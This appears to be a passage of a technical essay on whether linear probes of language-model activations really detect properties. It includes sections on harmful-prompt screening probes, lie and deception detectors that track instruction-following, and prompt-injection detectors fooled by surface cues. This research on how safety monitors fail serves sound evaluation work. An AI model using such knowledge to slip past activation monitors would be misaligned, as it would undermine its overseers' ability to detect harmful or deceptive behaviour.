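Companies want to screen the prompts that users send to a language model, and a probe adds little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether such probes detect harm. They used the last layer's representation of the last token in seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe to distinguish harmless instructions in the Alpaca dataset from harmful prompts in either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then tested the probes on three datasets not used in training. The ranges below cover all seven models.

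| Test prompts | Accuracy after training on BeaverTailsEval (%) | Accuracy after training on ForbiddenQuestions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the training datasets | 99.2–100 | 98.8–99.4 |
| Dolly (all harmless) | 79.2–87.6 | 89.0–95.2 |
| HarmBench (all harmful) | 10.5–30.5 | 0.0–7.5 |
| AdvBench (all harmful) | 12.1–43.4 | 0.4–15.2 |

Of the three outside datasets, Dolly contains only harmless prompts, while HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful ones. Accuracy on HarmBench and AdvBench is therefore the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught. A probe that called every prompt harmless would get 100% on Dolly and 0% on the other two, so high accuracy on Dolly alone is weak evidence that a probe works. One probe on Gemma-3-27b caught none of the HarmBench prompts but flagged 10.2% of the Dolly prompts. Nine of the 14 probes flagged a larger share of Dolly than of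 HarmBench. An overly strict cutoff would make a probe miss harmful prompts, but it would not make a probe with a sound ranking flag a larger share of harmless prompts than of harmful ones.

One plausible cue is grammatical form. Alpaca consists largely of instructions and ForbiddenQuestions of questions, so a probe could separate them by form alone and then misclassify the harmful instructions in AdvBench as harmless. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they showed that the training data were easy to separate by wording. They fitted Naive Bayes classifiers, which classify a prompt by how often its words and short word sequences occur in each class. These classifiers scored between 84% and 100% on held-out prompts from the same datasets, and mostly above 95%. A probe could therefore have succeeded by using word patterns, but this result does not show whether it did.

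Their rewritten prompts are more direct evidence. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt but kept the sentence structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes flagged only 0% to 17%. The content was harmless both times, so the phrasing must have caused much of the difference. GPT-4o may also have a style of its own that the probes associated with harmless text, which would exaggerate the drop. Individual words mattered too, since the probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

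Changing the layer or using a more flexible probe made little difference. Even probes on the first layer scored 94% to 98% on the original datasets, which suggests that the task required little of what the model computes in later layers. A small neural network did no better than the linear probes on the prompts whose harmful content had been replaced.

### Truth and compliance

Word counts would not reveal every cue. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* that many of the lie-detection probes they studied respond to whether an answer follows instructions.

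Three open models answered questions such as whether the Earth is a globe, once as an ordinary assistant and once in a role such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Filtering left only correct answers from the assistant and false answers from the roles. The test was how well eight earlier probes, one in two versions, ranked the correct answers above the false ones. On Llama 3.3 70B, six of the nine AUROC scores were between 0.86 and 0.94.

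But here the system prompt, the instruction that sets up the model's role, reveals the label, because every false answer follows a prompt to play a role and every correct one follows the ordinary assistant prompt. So von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same role-playing prompt and scored them again. They also wrote a test in which a correct answer always breaks an instruction. The model has to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets. The correct answer is "(13)", which has the wrong brackets, and the false answer is "[11]".

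| What the probe's training data contrasted | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the role-playing prompt | Correct answer breaks the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
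| Stories with a motive to deceive or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to being a helpful AI | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to being deceptive | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

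In the brackets test, eight of the nine earlier scores are below 0.4. The exception comes from a probe that ranked answers the wrong way round in the original comparison. The test reverses the correlation between truth and compliance, like the last row of the full-stop example, so a probe that responded only to truth would score 1. A score of 0.032 means the probe ranked the false answer above the correct one in about 97% of pairs. That probe may well respond to truth too, but it responds more strongly to compliance.

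Compliance does not explain everything, though. The probe that scored 0.032 with the brackets scored 0.901 after the role-playing prompt, where a correct answer also goes against what the prompt asks for. The probe may have picked up something closer to following explicit instructions than to compliance in general. The role-playing scores also depend on how lying is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when it suits the role. Someone who thinks an actor isn't lying could object to that definition, though the correct answer to a sum such as 7 plus 6 doesn't depend on the role.

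Their own probe uses simple facts about cities, translations and chemical elements. A third of its training examples include an instruction to answer falsely, but the labels still record whether the answer is factually correct, so compliance no longer coincides with truth across the training set. As they acknowledge, this makes a perfect score in the brackets test unsurprising. The role-playing results are stronger evidence because the training data contained no role-play, and the probe still scored at least 0.900 on all three models. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect in the brackets test and two similar tests, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the role-playing prompt.

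### Text-only classifiers

The easiest safeguard is to train a classifier on the text alone and compare it with the probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a common method, TF-IDF, which turns a prompt into a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. A word's number is higher if the word occurs often in that prompt and lower if it occurs in most prompts. A logistic regression on these lists is the same kind of classifier as a logistic probe, but it uses weighted word counts instead of activations.

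*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both the most frequent label and the best text-only classifier. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), the task was to sort questions into six levels of thinking. Guessing gives 16.7%, but a TF-IDF classifier reached 73%, so a probe with 75% accuracy would have added almost nothing. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that search the web pages and files an AI agent reads for hidden instructions. Without using any words, a classifier based only on position in the conversation and text lengths reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 in the standard evaluation.

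How much activations add to what the text alone provides varies with the property. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 from TF-IDF alone for toxic texts and jailbreaks, which tend to have distinctive vocabulary. For sentiment, TF-IDF scored 0.83 and a method based on activations scored 0.97, since word counts don't capture the meaning of phrases like "not bad". In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes that classified the steps in a model's written reasoning by type beat a text-only classifier overall, but not for steps that break a problem into parts, where the wording is formulaic.

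A more demanding comparison uses texts whose wording points to the wrong label. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict what a request requires, for example whether the answer has to come from an outside source. They also wrote 220 misleading requests. One mentions a report called "Current Stock", which suggests a need to look up live inventory, but the request already contains the answer. The probes on all four models beat the best text-only classifier by 20 to 24 percentage points, which is good evidence that the probes used more than vocabulary.

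By the data processing argument, the text contains at least as much information about the property as the representation does, so a sufficiently powerful text classifier could match any probe. Beating a text-only classifier therefore shows only that the probe did better than that particular classifier. A tie is also ambiguous, because the probe might detect the property while the classifier relies on a surface cue. TF-IDF with logistic regression adds up separate evidence for each word, so it would be poor at detecting whether the brackets in an answer match those in an instruction.

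### Matched pairs

A researcher can also remove a cue from the data by pairing every positive example with a negative one that is as similar as possible. Kale and Vishwanath paired each attack with the same conversation without the hidden instruction, and added harmless text formatted like an attack. Standard probes raised false alarms on 41% to 80% of the conversations without an attack and on 92% to 98% of the lookalikes. Training on such pairs, with nothing else changed, lowered these rates to 4% to 27% and 3% to 16%, respectively. With a cutoff set on normal traffic, the new probes caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 91% for the standard probes. These false alarm rates come from applications that also appeared in training. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the share of attacks caught depended on the model and the cutoff.

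Matched pairs remove only the differences that the researcher thought to match. One of the lie detectors in von Klinski and colleagues' comparison was trained on honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt. Its score barely moved when both answers followed the role-playing prompt, as one would hope. But in its training data, honest replies always repeated information from the system prompt and dishonest ones contradicted it, so agreement with the prompt still went along with honesty. This may be why the probe did so badly in the brackets test.

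Writing pairs by hand is slow, so researchers now often have a language model write them, which can introduce new errors. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) used a model to generate pairs with matching sentence structure, then relabeled them with model-based classifiers. The paper acknowledges that the resulting number of wrong labels is unknown. A probe can also exploit any phrasing that the generating model tends to use for one class and not the other. Running a text-only classifier on the finished pairs is a simple check for this.

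### Holding out a whole dataset

Random splits put the same quirks into the training set and the test set. Keeping an entire dataset for testing avoids this, and Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, did it systematically. They had 6,049 essays by language learners from nine collections in seven languages, each labelled with a proficiency level from A1 (beginner) upwards. They trained five kinds of probe on seven embedding models, which are language models built to turn a text into one vector. Their measure was quadratic weighted kappa:

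κ = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error after shuffling the predictions)

κ weights each error by the square of its size in levels, so an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The average κ over all probes was 0.587 when the test essays came from the same nine collections as the training essays. It fell to 0.379 when the probes were trained on eight collections and tested on the ninth.

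The data contain many shortcuts. For example, 804 of the 806 Italian essays are at level B1 or below, so a probe that recognises Italian can rule out the higher levels without judging the writing. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes learned regularities like this, as well as topics and task types, and that the models do not straightforwardly encode proficiency across languages.

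However, the drop overstates the role of cues in the activations. A baseline that used only essay length, sentence length and word length also fell, from 0.446 to 0.336, and the probes' lead over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Holding out a collection often removes an entire language from the training data, and a probe could fail on Estonian for reasons unrelated to topic. The labels may not be comparable across collections, because some had several raters judge each essay while another took the level from the student's course. Finally, the same error lowers kappa more in a collection with a narrow range of levels, such as the Italian one, because even shuffled predictions would be close to the true levels when nearly all the essays are at A2 or B1.

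Passing this kind of test is also weaker evidence if the datasets share a cue. For example, ten collections of harmful prompts might all be short English instructions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones. A holdout would miss this failure if every dataset contained only short texts.

### Nuisance controls

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, tries to turn the text-only comparison into a statistical test of whether a model saw a benchmark during training. A probe that can tell the benchmark's items from comparable unseen items might be detecting memory, but it will also use any other difference between the two sets. Several test collections divide seen from unseen texts by date, and Das and colleagues had found that a classifier without access to the model can separate these by topic and style.

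Braun's starting requirement is that nobody looking only at the texts could tell which set an item came from. Randomly choosing which half of a pool goes into the training data guarantees this, but most benchmarks have no such counterpart. He then trains a second classifier on nuisance variables, meaning differences between the sets that have nothing to do with memory. They include averaged token embeddings, sequences of characters, simple statistics such as length, and how predictable the text is to an unrelated model. The natural measure at layer l is

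excess(l) = accuracy of the probe at layer l − accuracy of the nuisance classifier

This test has the same form as subtracting the best text-only score, and Braun found that it can fail badly. He simulated data in which the sets differed only in nuisance variables, so every positive finding was false. The test gave false positives 3% of the time with 96 nuisance variables, as many as there were activations, and 99% of the time with 1,200. With the same number of examples, a classifier with more variables estimates its weights less accurately. The nuisance classifier's accuracy therefore fell from 65% to 57%, which made the probe look better by comparison. TF-IDF usually has many thousands of variables, so subtracting its score from a probe's may lead to the same error.

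Braun's alternative compares probe accuracies across layers. He takes a weighted sum of the accuracies, with weights that sum to zero, which cancels the nuisance score because it is the same at every layer. Surface differences may be easier to read at some layers than at others, so he also subtracts, as a placebo, the accuracies of probes that separate two groups of unseen items chosen to differ in their surface wording.

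The corrected test worked well in simulation but had problems on real models, where the placebo varied more between random splits than the quantity it was supposed to correct. Once Braun included that variation, one result's p-value rose from 0.0075, which would normally count as strong evidence, to 0.0745, and he reports no contamination in any model. He also notes that a probe that beats every listed nuisance variable might still be using an unlisted one. His work is a single-author preprint, but the warning about subtracting baselines deserves attention and is easy to check on other data.

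### Failure under distribution shift

A probe can fail on new data even when the model represents the property there. In the full-stop example, the representation had a coordinate that agreed with truth 80% of the time in every collection, but the probe scored only 10% on the last collection. A probe trained on data where full stops were unrelated to truth would have scored 80%.

A probe's accuracy can drop on a new dataset even if the probe hasn't learned a surface cue. Suppose a probe's score, w·h + b, is 2 for every positive text and −2 for every negative one. If the new texts are longer and this lowers every score by 3, the scores become −1 and −5, and the probe classifies every text as negative. Accuracy drops to 50% on a balanced dataset, but AUROC is still 1 because every positive text still scores higher than every negative one. Wang and colleagues report only accuracy at a fixed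 cutoff. The same shift on both datasets cannot explain why so many of their probes flagged Dolly more often than HarmBench, but a different shift on each could. AUROC on outside datasets that contain both harmful and harmless prompts would have been more informative.

Wang and colleagues' own data partly support the reply. When they directly asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts, including those in HarmBench and AdvBench. The models can therefore evidently distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. But asking the question changes what the model computes, so the answer may not have been readable from the representation of the prompt alone.

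In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe for Llama-3.1-8B on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets, where its AUROC was 0.606, 0.706 and 0.874. Probes trained on the new datasets, using only the 100 directions along which the role-playing activations vary most, reached 0.869 to 0.950, but they may have learned cues of their own from the new data. Stronger evidence comes from a further experiment, in which Yoo and Skapars restricted the original probe to between 8 and 15 of those directions and fitted its weights on role-playing data only. This raised the AUROC on the hardest dataset from 0.606 to 0.832. They chose the directions using labels from the new datasets, so this is not a method for unseen data, but the result shows that some directions were useful on both the role-playing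 data and the new data, and that ordinary training had led the probe to rely on others. The evidence comes from one layer of one model.

Failure on outside data is therefore much stronger evidence against a particular probe than against the representation. Wang and colleagues go too far when they call superficial pattern-learning inherent to probing, since Kale and Vishwanath removed most false alarms by changing only the training data. To argue that the model lacks the property in a form that probes can read, researchers would also need to show that probes trained on varied data fail, using labels that mean the same thing in every dataset. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan come closer to that than most, with eight collections in every training set, but their labels are too uneven to support the conclusion.

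## Whether the model uses what a probe can read

Even if a probe has learned the right property and no surface cue explains its accuracy, it describes only the representation. A language model uses a piece of information if removing or changing it alters the model's output in the expected way. For example, if a model uses tense to choose the verb after "Yesterday she", erasing tense should bring the probabilities of "walked" and "walks" closer together, and switching past to present should favour "walks".

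*LEACE* (2023) states that a model can use a property only if its outputs, and therefore the representations they come from, have mutual information with that property. But a representation can also contain information that the model doesn't use. Transformer blocks add to a representation instead of replacing it, so information from the input can stay there through many layers without any later block acting on it. A model may also compute a property as an intermediate step, and the property may remain in the representation after it is no longer needed.

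### Training on a task that does not need the property

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on a task where a property could not help, then probed for that property. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept the 69,652 pairs whose main verbs are all in the past tense, out of the 392,702 training pairs in the MultiNLI dataset. Tense is the same throughout these pairs, so it cannot help a model choose between answers. They built similar collections with only singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and only singular objects (43,178 pairs).

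For comparison, they trained the same kinds of encoder on equally large samples of MultiNLI in which the property varied. Probes with 200 hidden units then predicted the property from the encoders' vectors for new sentences. Half of these sentences had each value of the property, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Encoder | Tense varied (%) | Tense constant (%) | Subject varied (%) | Subject constant (%) | Object varied (%) | Object constant (%) |
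|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 74.4 |
| Recurrent, average of states | 82.9 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| Recurrent, maximum of states | 81.1 | 81.0 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| Recurrent, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 78.9 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

The largest difference is 2.6 points. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense was only 61% to 64%. It was again about the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

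They also built an artificial task in which the answer depended only on whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random, and a probe could still detect it well above chance. Encoders with smaller vectors retained less of this irrelevant information, while changing the size of the probe made little difference.

A probe's accuracy on tense is about the same whether or not the task rewards tense, so it can't be used to tell whether a model uses tense. The results don't show that a model trained on ordinary data ignores it. The encoders were small and older than today's transformers, but larger representations have more room for information that the task doesn't need.

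### Projecting a direction out

One way to test whether a model uses a property is to remove the property from its representations and see how its behavior changes. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which uses the probe itself to identify what to remove. For a property with two values, INLP works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe on the representations. Its weight vector w is the direction it relies on.
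2. Subtract from every representation its component along w: h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w
3. Train a new probe on the altered representations and project out its direction too. Continue until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Insert the altered representations into the model, run the remaining layers, and compare the predictions with the original ones.

For example, let h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1). Then w·h = 4 and ‖w‖² = 2, so h′ = (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1). The product w·h′ is zero for this and every other representation, so the old probe now gives every text the same score. A new probe may still succeed, because several directions often carry part of the same information. For a property with more than two values, each round removes the directions of all the probe's weight vectors.

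### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this procedure to BERT, a transformer trained to predict hidden words, with 768-coordinate representations. They removed six grammatical properties from the final layer, one at a time, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before any removal, BERT's accuracy was 94% when the word was visible in the input.

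Almost any damage to a representation can hurt predictions, so each experiment was repeated with the same number of random directions removed. A drop in performance counts as evidence that the model uses the removed information only if it exceeds the drop from random removal.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Most common label (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) | Word accuracy after removing the property (%) |
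|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The 12 parts of speech give the clearest evidence that the model uses information a probe can read. Removing them lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4.5 for removing random directions. Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. Probes predicted them about 25 points better than guessing, yet word prediction improved slightly after they were removed. The result for grammatical relations shows very little, because removing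 any 738 of the 768 directions destroys nearly everything.

With the word hidden, as in BERT's training, the original accuracy was 57%. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered it to 33%, while random removal lowered it to 55%. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In the examples that Elazar and colleagues inspected, the model replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final". Choosing the wrong part of speech is the kind of error expected after this removal, and general damage to the model would not be expected to cause it so often.

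Elazar and colleagues also found almost no correlation across the six properties between probe accuracy and the damage from removal. This is weak evidence because there are only six data points and the number of directions removed varied so much between properties. The phrase-boundary result is stronger evidence. These results are specific to the final layer, after which BERT only has to turn the representation into a word. When the word was hidden, removing phrase-boundary information did the most harm in the middle layers. A property can therefore influence the output through an earlier layer and remain in the last layer without being used there.

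Elazar and colleagues also tested whether the projection had removed more than the property, by giving the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retraining the word-prediction step. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so the projection for grammatical relations had removed other information too. This control is lenient, since the retraining and the extra inputs can improve predictions by themselves. An undamaged model with the same additions gained 3 to 4 points.

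### Nonlinear traces

INLP stops when linear probes fail, but the model's nonlinear layers may still be able to extract the information. In the earlier XOR example, a logistic probe did no better than chance, so INLP would stop before removing anything. The next layer could still compute whether the statement is true and use the result.

BERT showed signs of this kind of recovery. Elazar and colleagues left the word visible, removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, and trained new probes on the layers above. These probes scored only 6 to 13 points below normal, so the later layers must have rebuilt the information from nonlinear traces or from the representations of other tokens. A small drop in word accuracy after removal from one early layer is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use the property.

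*Shielded Representations* (2023) removes information using a nonlinear probe. It projects along the gradient of a neural network probe, the direction in which the probe's score changes fastest at a given representation. However, *LEACE* reports that erasers fitted to one kind of nonlinear classifier often fail against another. It conjectures that no practical method can defeat all nonlinear classifiers without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

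### Probes that rely on correlated information

Removing what a probe uses can also remove too much. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can rely on correlated information even when the property has coordinates of its own that predict it perfectly. The proof covers probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Logistic probes approach the same solution if trained long enough on separable data.

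An invented example shows why. It has four equally common points, each with two coordinates. Coordinate p carries the property, and coordinate m carries what the model needs for its main task.

| m | p | Property |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes |
| −1 | 3 | yes |
| −1 | −1 | no |
| 1 | −3 | no |

The sign of p always gives the property, and m is uncorrelated with the property. A probe that uses only p has a margin of 1, set by the points where p is 1 or −1. At those points m has the same sign as p, so the boundary of a probe with w = (1, 1) is further from them. That probe has a margin of √2 (about 1.41) at all four points. The training procedure selects this tilted probe, although both are 100% accurate.

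Projecting out (1, 1) then maps both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (0, 0). A main-task classifier that uses only m, not the property, can no longer distinguish them. Under amnesic probing, the resulting drop in main-task performance would count as evidence that the classifier uses the property.

Kumar and colleagues tested the prediction on classifiers trained on examples with only one value of the property, so that nothing in training rewarded its use. One classifier detected contradictions between sentences, and the property was the presence of words such as "never". Whenever that property was correlated with contradiction in the data given to INLP, repeated projection eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing. On two Twitter tasks, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping early did not solve the problem. On an artificial task, a classifier partway through the procedure depended more on the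 unwanted property than at the start, because the projection had mixed information about the property with information about the task.

These experiments are less direct evidence against amnesic probing than Kumar and colleagues suggest. They describe the method as counting any drop in performance as evidence that the model uses a property, but Elazar and colleagues require a larger drop than removing random directions causes. Also, a classifier trained on only one value of a property has not learned to ignore the other value, so it may not be as clean as intended. But the random control would not detect the failure in the example above, because random directions in a 768-dimensional space would mostly miss m, while the tilted probe's direction always overlaps with it.

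### Closed-form erasure

Much of the damage comes from choosing directions with a trained probe and needing many rounds to finish. *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure) proves that neither is necessary. No linear classifier can beat a constant guess, as measured by any convex loss such as cross-entropy, if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of the property, so making these averages equal is enough.

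For a property with two values, let d be the difference between the two averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each pair of coordinates varies together. If Σ is invertible, the LEACE formula reduces to

h′ = h − [(Σ⁻¹d)·(h − μ) / (d·Σ⁻¹d)] d

Every representation moves only along d, and the fraction sets how far. Among all linear maps with an added constant that make the averages equal, this choice changes the representations least in mean squared distance. A simpler variant, mean projection, removes the whole component along d. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single mean projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the rest of the space less.

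In the four-point example, the averages are (0, 2) and (0, −2), so d lies along p and both methods leave m untouched. That answers the objection for this example but not in general. If the points where m and p share a sign made up 90% of the data, the averages would be (0.8, 1.2) and (−0.8, −1.2). Any method would then have to change m to make the averages equal, because m itself predicts the property. Balancing the data before removal helps. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a newer method, SPLINCE, that preserves the covariance between the representation and the main task's labels.

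*LEACE* repeats part of the BERT experiment with 18 parts of speech and the words visible. After twenty rounds of INLP had removed 360 dimensions, a classifier still did better than guessing. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also found layer 11 the most important with visible words, after subtracting the effect of removing random dimensions, which suggests that this control worked in that case. Probes read part of speech best at earlier layers.

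*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports weaker results for the original procedure, which uses INLP. In two of its three cases, removing random directions harmed performance more than INLP did, so INLP gave no evidence in those cases that the model used the property. Random removal never did more harm than mean projection or LEACE, and the model also recovered better after these methods when it was given the labels again.

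Because LEACE changes representations so little, one can apply it at every layer in turn, which prevents later layers from restoring a linear form of the property. *LEACE* does this with part of speech and measures the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text. Erasure raised this from 0.69 to 1.73 bits for LLaMA 7B, an open model from 2023, and from 0.62 to 3.20 for Pythia 12B, another open model. Random erasure left LLaMA 7B at 0.69. A predictor that uses only token frequencies would need 2.66 bits on the same text, so Pythia 12B did worse after erasure than a model with no access to context. Part of the increase therefore probably reflects damage beyond the loss of part-of-speech information. An older erasure method caused even larger increases in every model, which *LEACE* attributes to such damage.

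### Steering along a probe's direction

Steering adds a property, instead of removing it, to test whether the model uses it. With a tense probe, for example, the researcher shifts the activation along the probe's direction w and checks whether the model's verbs change tense. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, sets a demanding standard for how the model's behavior should change. It shifts the activation until the probe gives the value that a changed input would have, then compares the model's actions with those it takes on the changed input.

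In an early example described by Belinkov, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to correct a language model's activations. The correction had little effect on ordinary text but improved the model's choice between forms such as "is" and "are" on sentences designed to test agreement. They concluded that probes can find information the model uses. The failure on phrase boundaries is compatible with this conclusion, because it shows only that probes do not always find such information.

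But steering along a probe's direction often fails. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a small single-author study, a probe could predict from the activations whether an answer would be correct, but none of seven ways of choosing a steering direction reliably made more answers correct. One reason is that the best direction for reading a property is often a poor one for changing it. Suppose one coordinate holds the property plus some noise, and another holds only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so w = (1, −1). If later layers read only the first coordinate, half of a push along w goes into the second and has no effect. Steering along the difference between the class averages, which is (1, 0) up to scale, would work better.

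*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) measured this mismatch in six concept-model pairs. The cosine between the probe's direction and the difference of averages was only 0.25 to 0.46, where 1 would mean the same direction. When side effects were held equal, the probe's direction steered weakly, and the cosine accounted for most of the shortfall. Steering with the difference of averages is a sensible second test before concluding that a model doesn't use a property.

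That test can also fail for other reasons. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that a nonlinear probe could read factual concepts from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering along the difference of averages had no effect. The test may also intervene at the wrong layer. In Chameleon-7B, a text and image model, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found a direction that a probe could read perfectly from the start of the network through layer 15, but intervening along it had the largest effect at layer 5.

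A successful steering experiment is better evidence than a failed one, provided that a random push of the same size has less effect. It shows that the later layers respond to the probe's direction. They may not rely on that direction in ordinary runs, however, since a large push can create activations that no text produces. And if the probe has picked up a correlate of the property, steering may work through that correlate.

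### Blame and responsibility

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) combines decoding and steering on current models. The models read stories with a bad outcome and rate a character's responsibility or blame as "no", "low", "medium" or "high". In one story, a platoon leader orders a strike on a building where he knows people are working. The properties studied are five factors from psychological theories of blame: whether the character acted intentionally, acted voluntarily, could foresee the outcome, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it.

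They trained logistic probes on five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the representation from which the model produces its rating. For the template-based stories, they held out one of eight scenario types at a time, so the probes could not succeed by recognising a familiar plot. Intention and duty were the easiest to decode, with close to 90% accuracy in the larger models, compared with 50% for guessing. On the three largest models, the probes beat a TF-IDF classifier at most layers.

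To test steering, Yu and colleagues first removed from each probe's direction the part it shared with the probes for the other factors. They then pushed the representation both ways along what remained, except where the rating was already at an end of the scale. They expected, for instance, that more intention would raise blame and less would lower it. The result had to be closer to this prediction than each of three alternatives: no push, a push in a random direction, and a push along a probe trained on shuffled labels. A combination of model, factor and type of rating passed at a layer if, for each alternative, significantly more than half of the held-out questions met this condition.

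At 60% of the way through the network, 33 of 50 combinations passed, compared with only 6 at 20% depth and 9 at the last layer. Intention and duty passed in all five models, for both blame and responsibility, at 60% and 80% depth. The factor for whether the character could have prevented the outcome rarely passed. At the last layer, the probes remained accurate but most pushes failed, so the factors were again decodable without a matching effect. The model has probably already turned the factors into a rating by that point.

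The three alternatives do not rule out one confound. Characters who act intentionally usually get more blame, so a probe for intention could partly read the blame rating the model is about to give. Pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction would then raise the rating even if the model did not use intention. Shuffling the labels removes the probe's link to the rating as well as its link to intention, so it cannot separate the two. A direction from a probe trained to predict the rating would be a better comparison.

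The pattern across layers is some evidence against this explanation, since a direction that only encoded the rating should work at least as well near the output. The differences between factors also suggest that the probes read more than the rating. For intention and duty, the study gives good evidence that the middle and later layers respond to what the probes read. To show that the models rely on these factors without steering, Yu and colleagues would also need to erase the factors from the models' representations and find that the ratings no longer depend on whether the character acted intentionally or had a duty to act.

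## Local explanations and Mishra et al. (2017)

Erasing or steering a property requires access to a model's activations, but a researcher can test a classifier without that access by hiding parts of one input and recording how the output changes. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from Ribeiro and colleagues, does this for any classifier. Mishra, Sturm and Dixon (2017) adapted LIME to audio in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Music Content Analysis* and used it to question a singing detector whose accuracy looked acceptable.

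### How LIME works

1. Split the input x into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text, patches of an image or segments of a recording. A vector z′ of ones and zeros then describes any version of the input, with 1 for a part that is present and 0 for a hidden one.
2. Draw many such vectors at random.
3. For each vector, build the matching input z by deleting the words, greying out the patches or silencing the segments. Run the classifier on it and record the output f(z), for example the probability of singing.
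4. Give each sample a weight, which is larger the closer the sample is to the original.
5. Fit a simple linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from the ones and zeros. Its weights are the attributions.

In symbols, the explanation is the model g, out of a set G of simple models, that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L(f, g, π) = the sum over all samples of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

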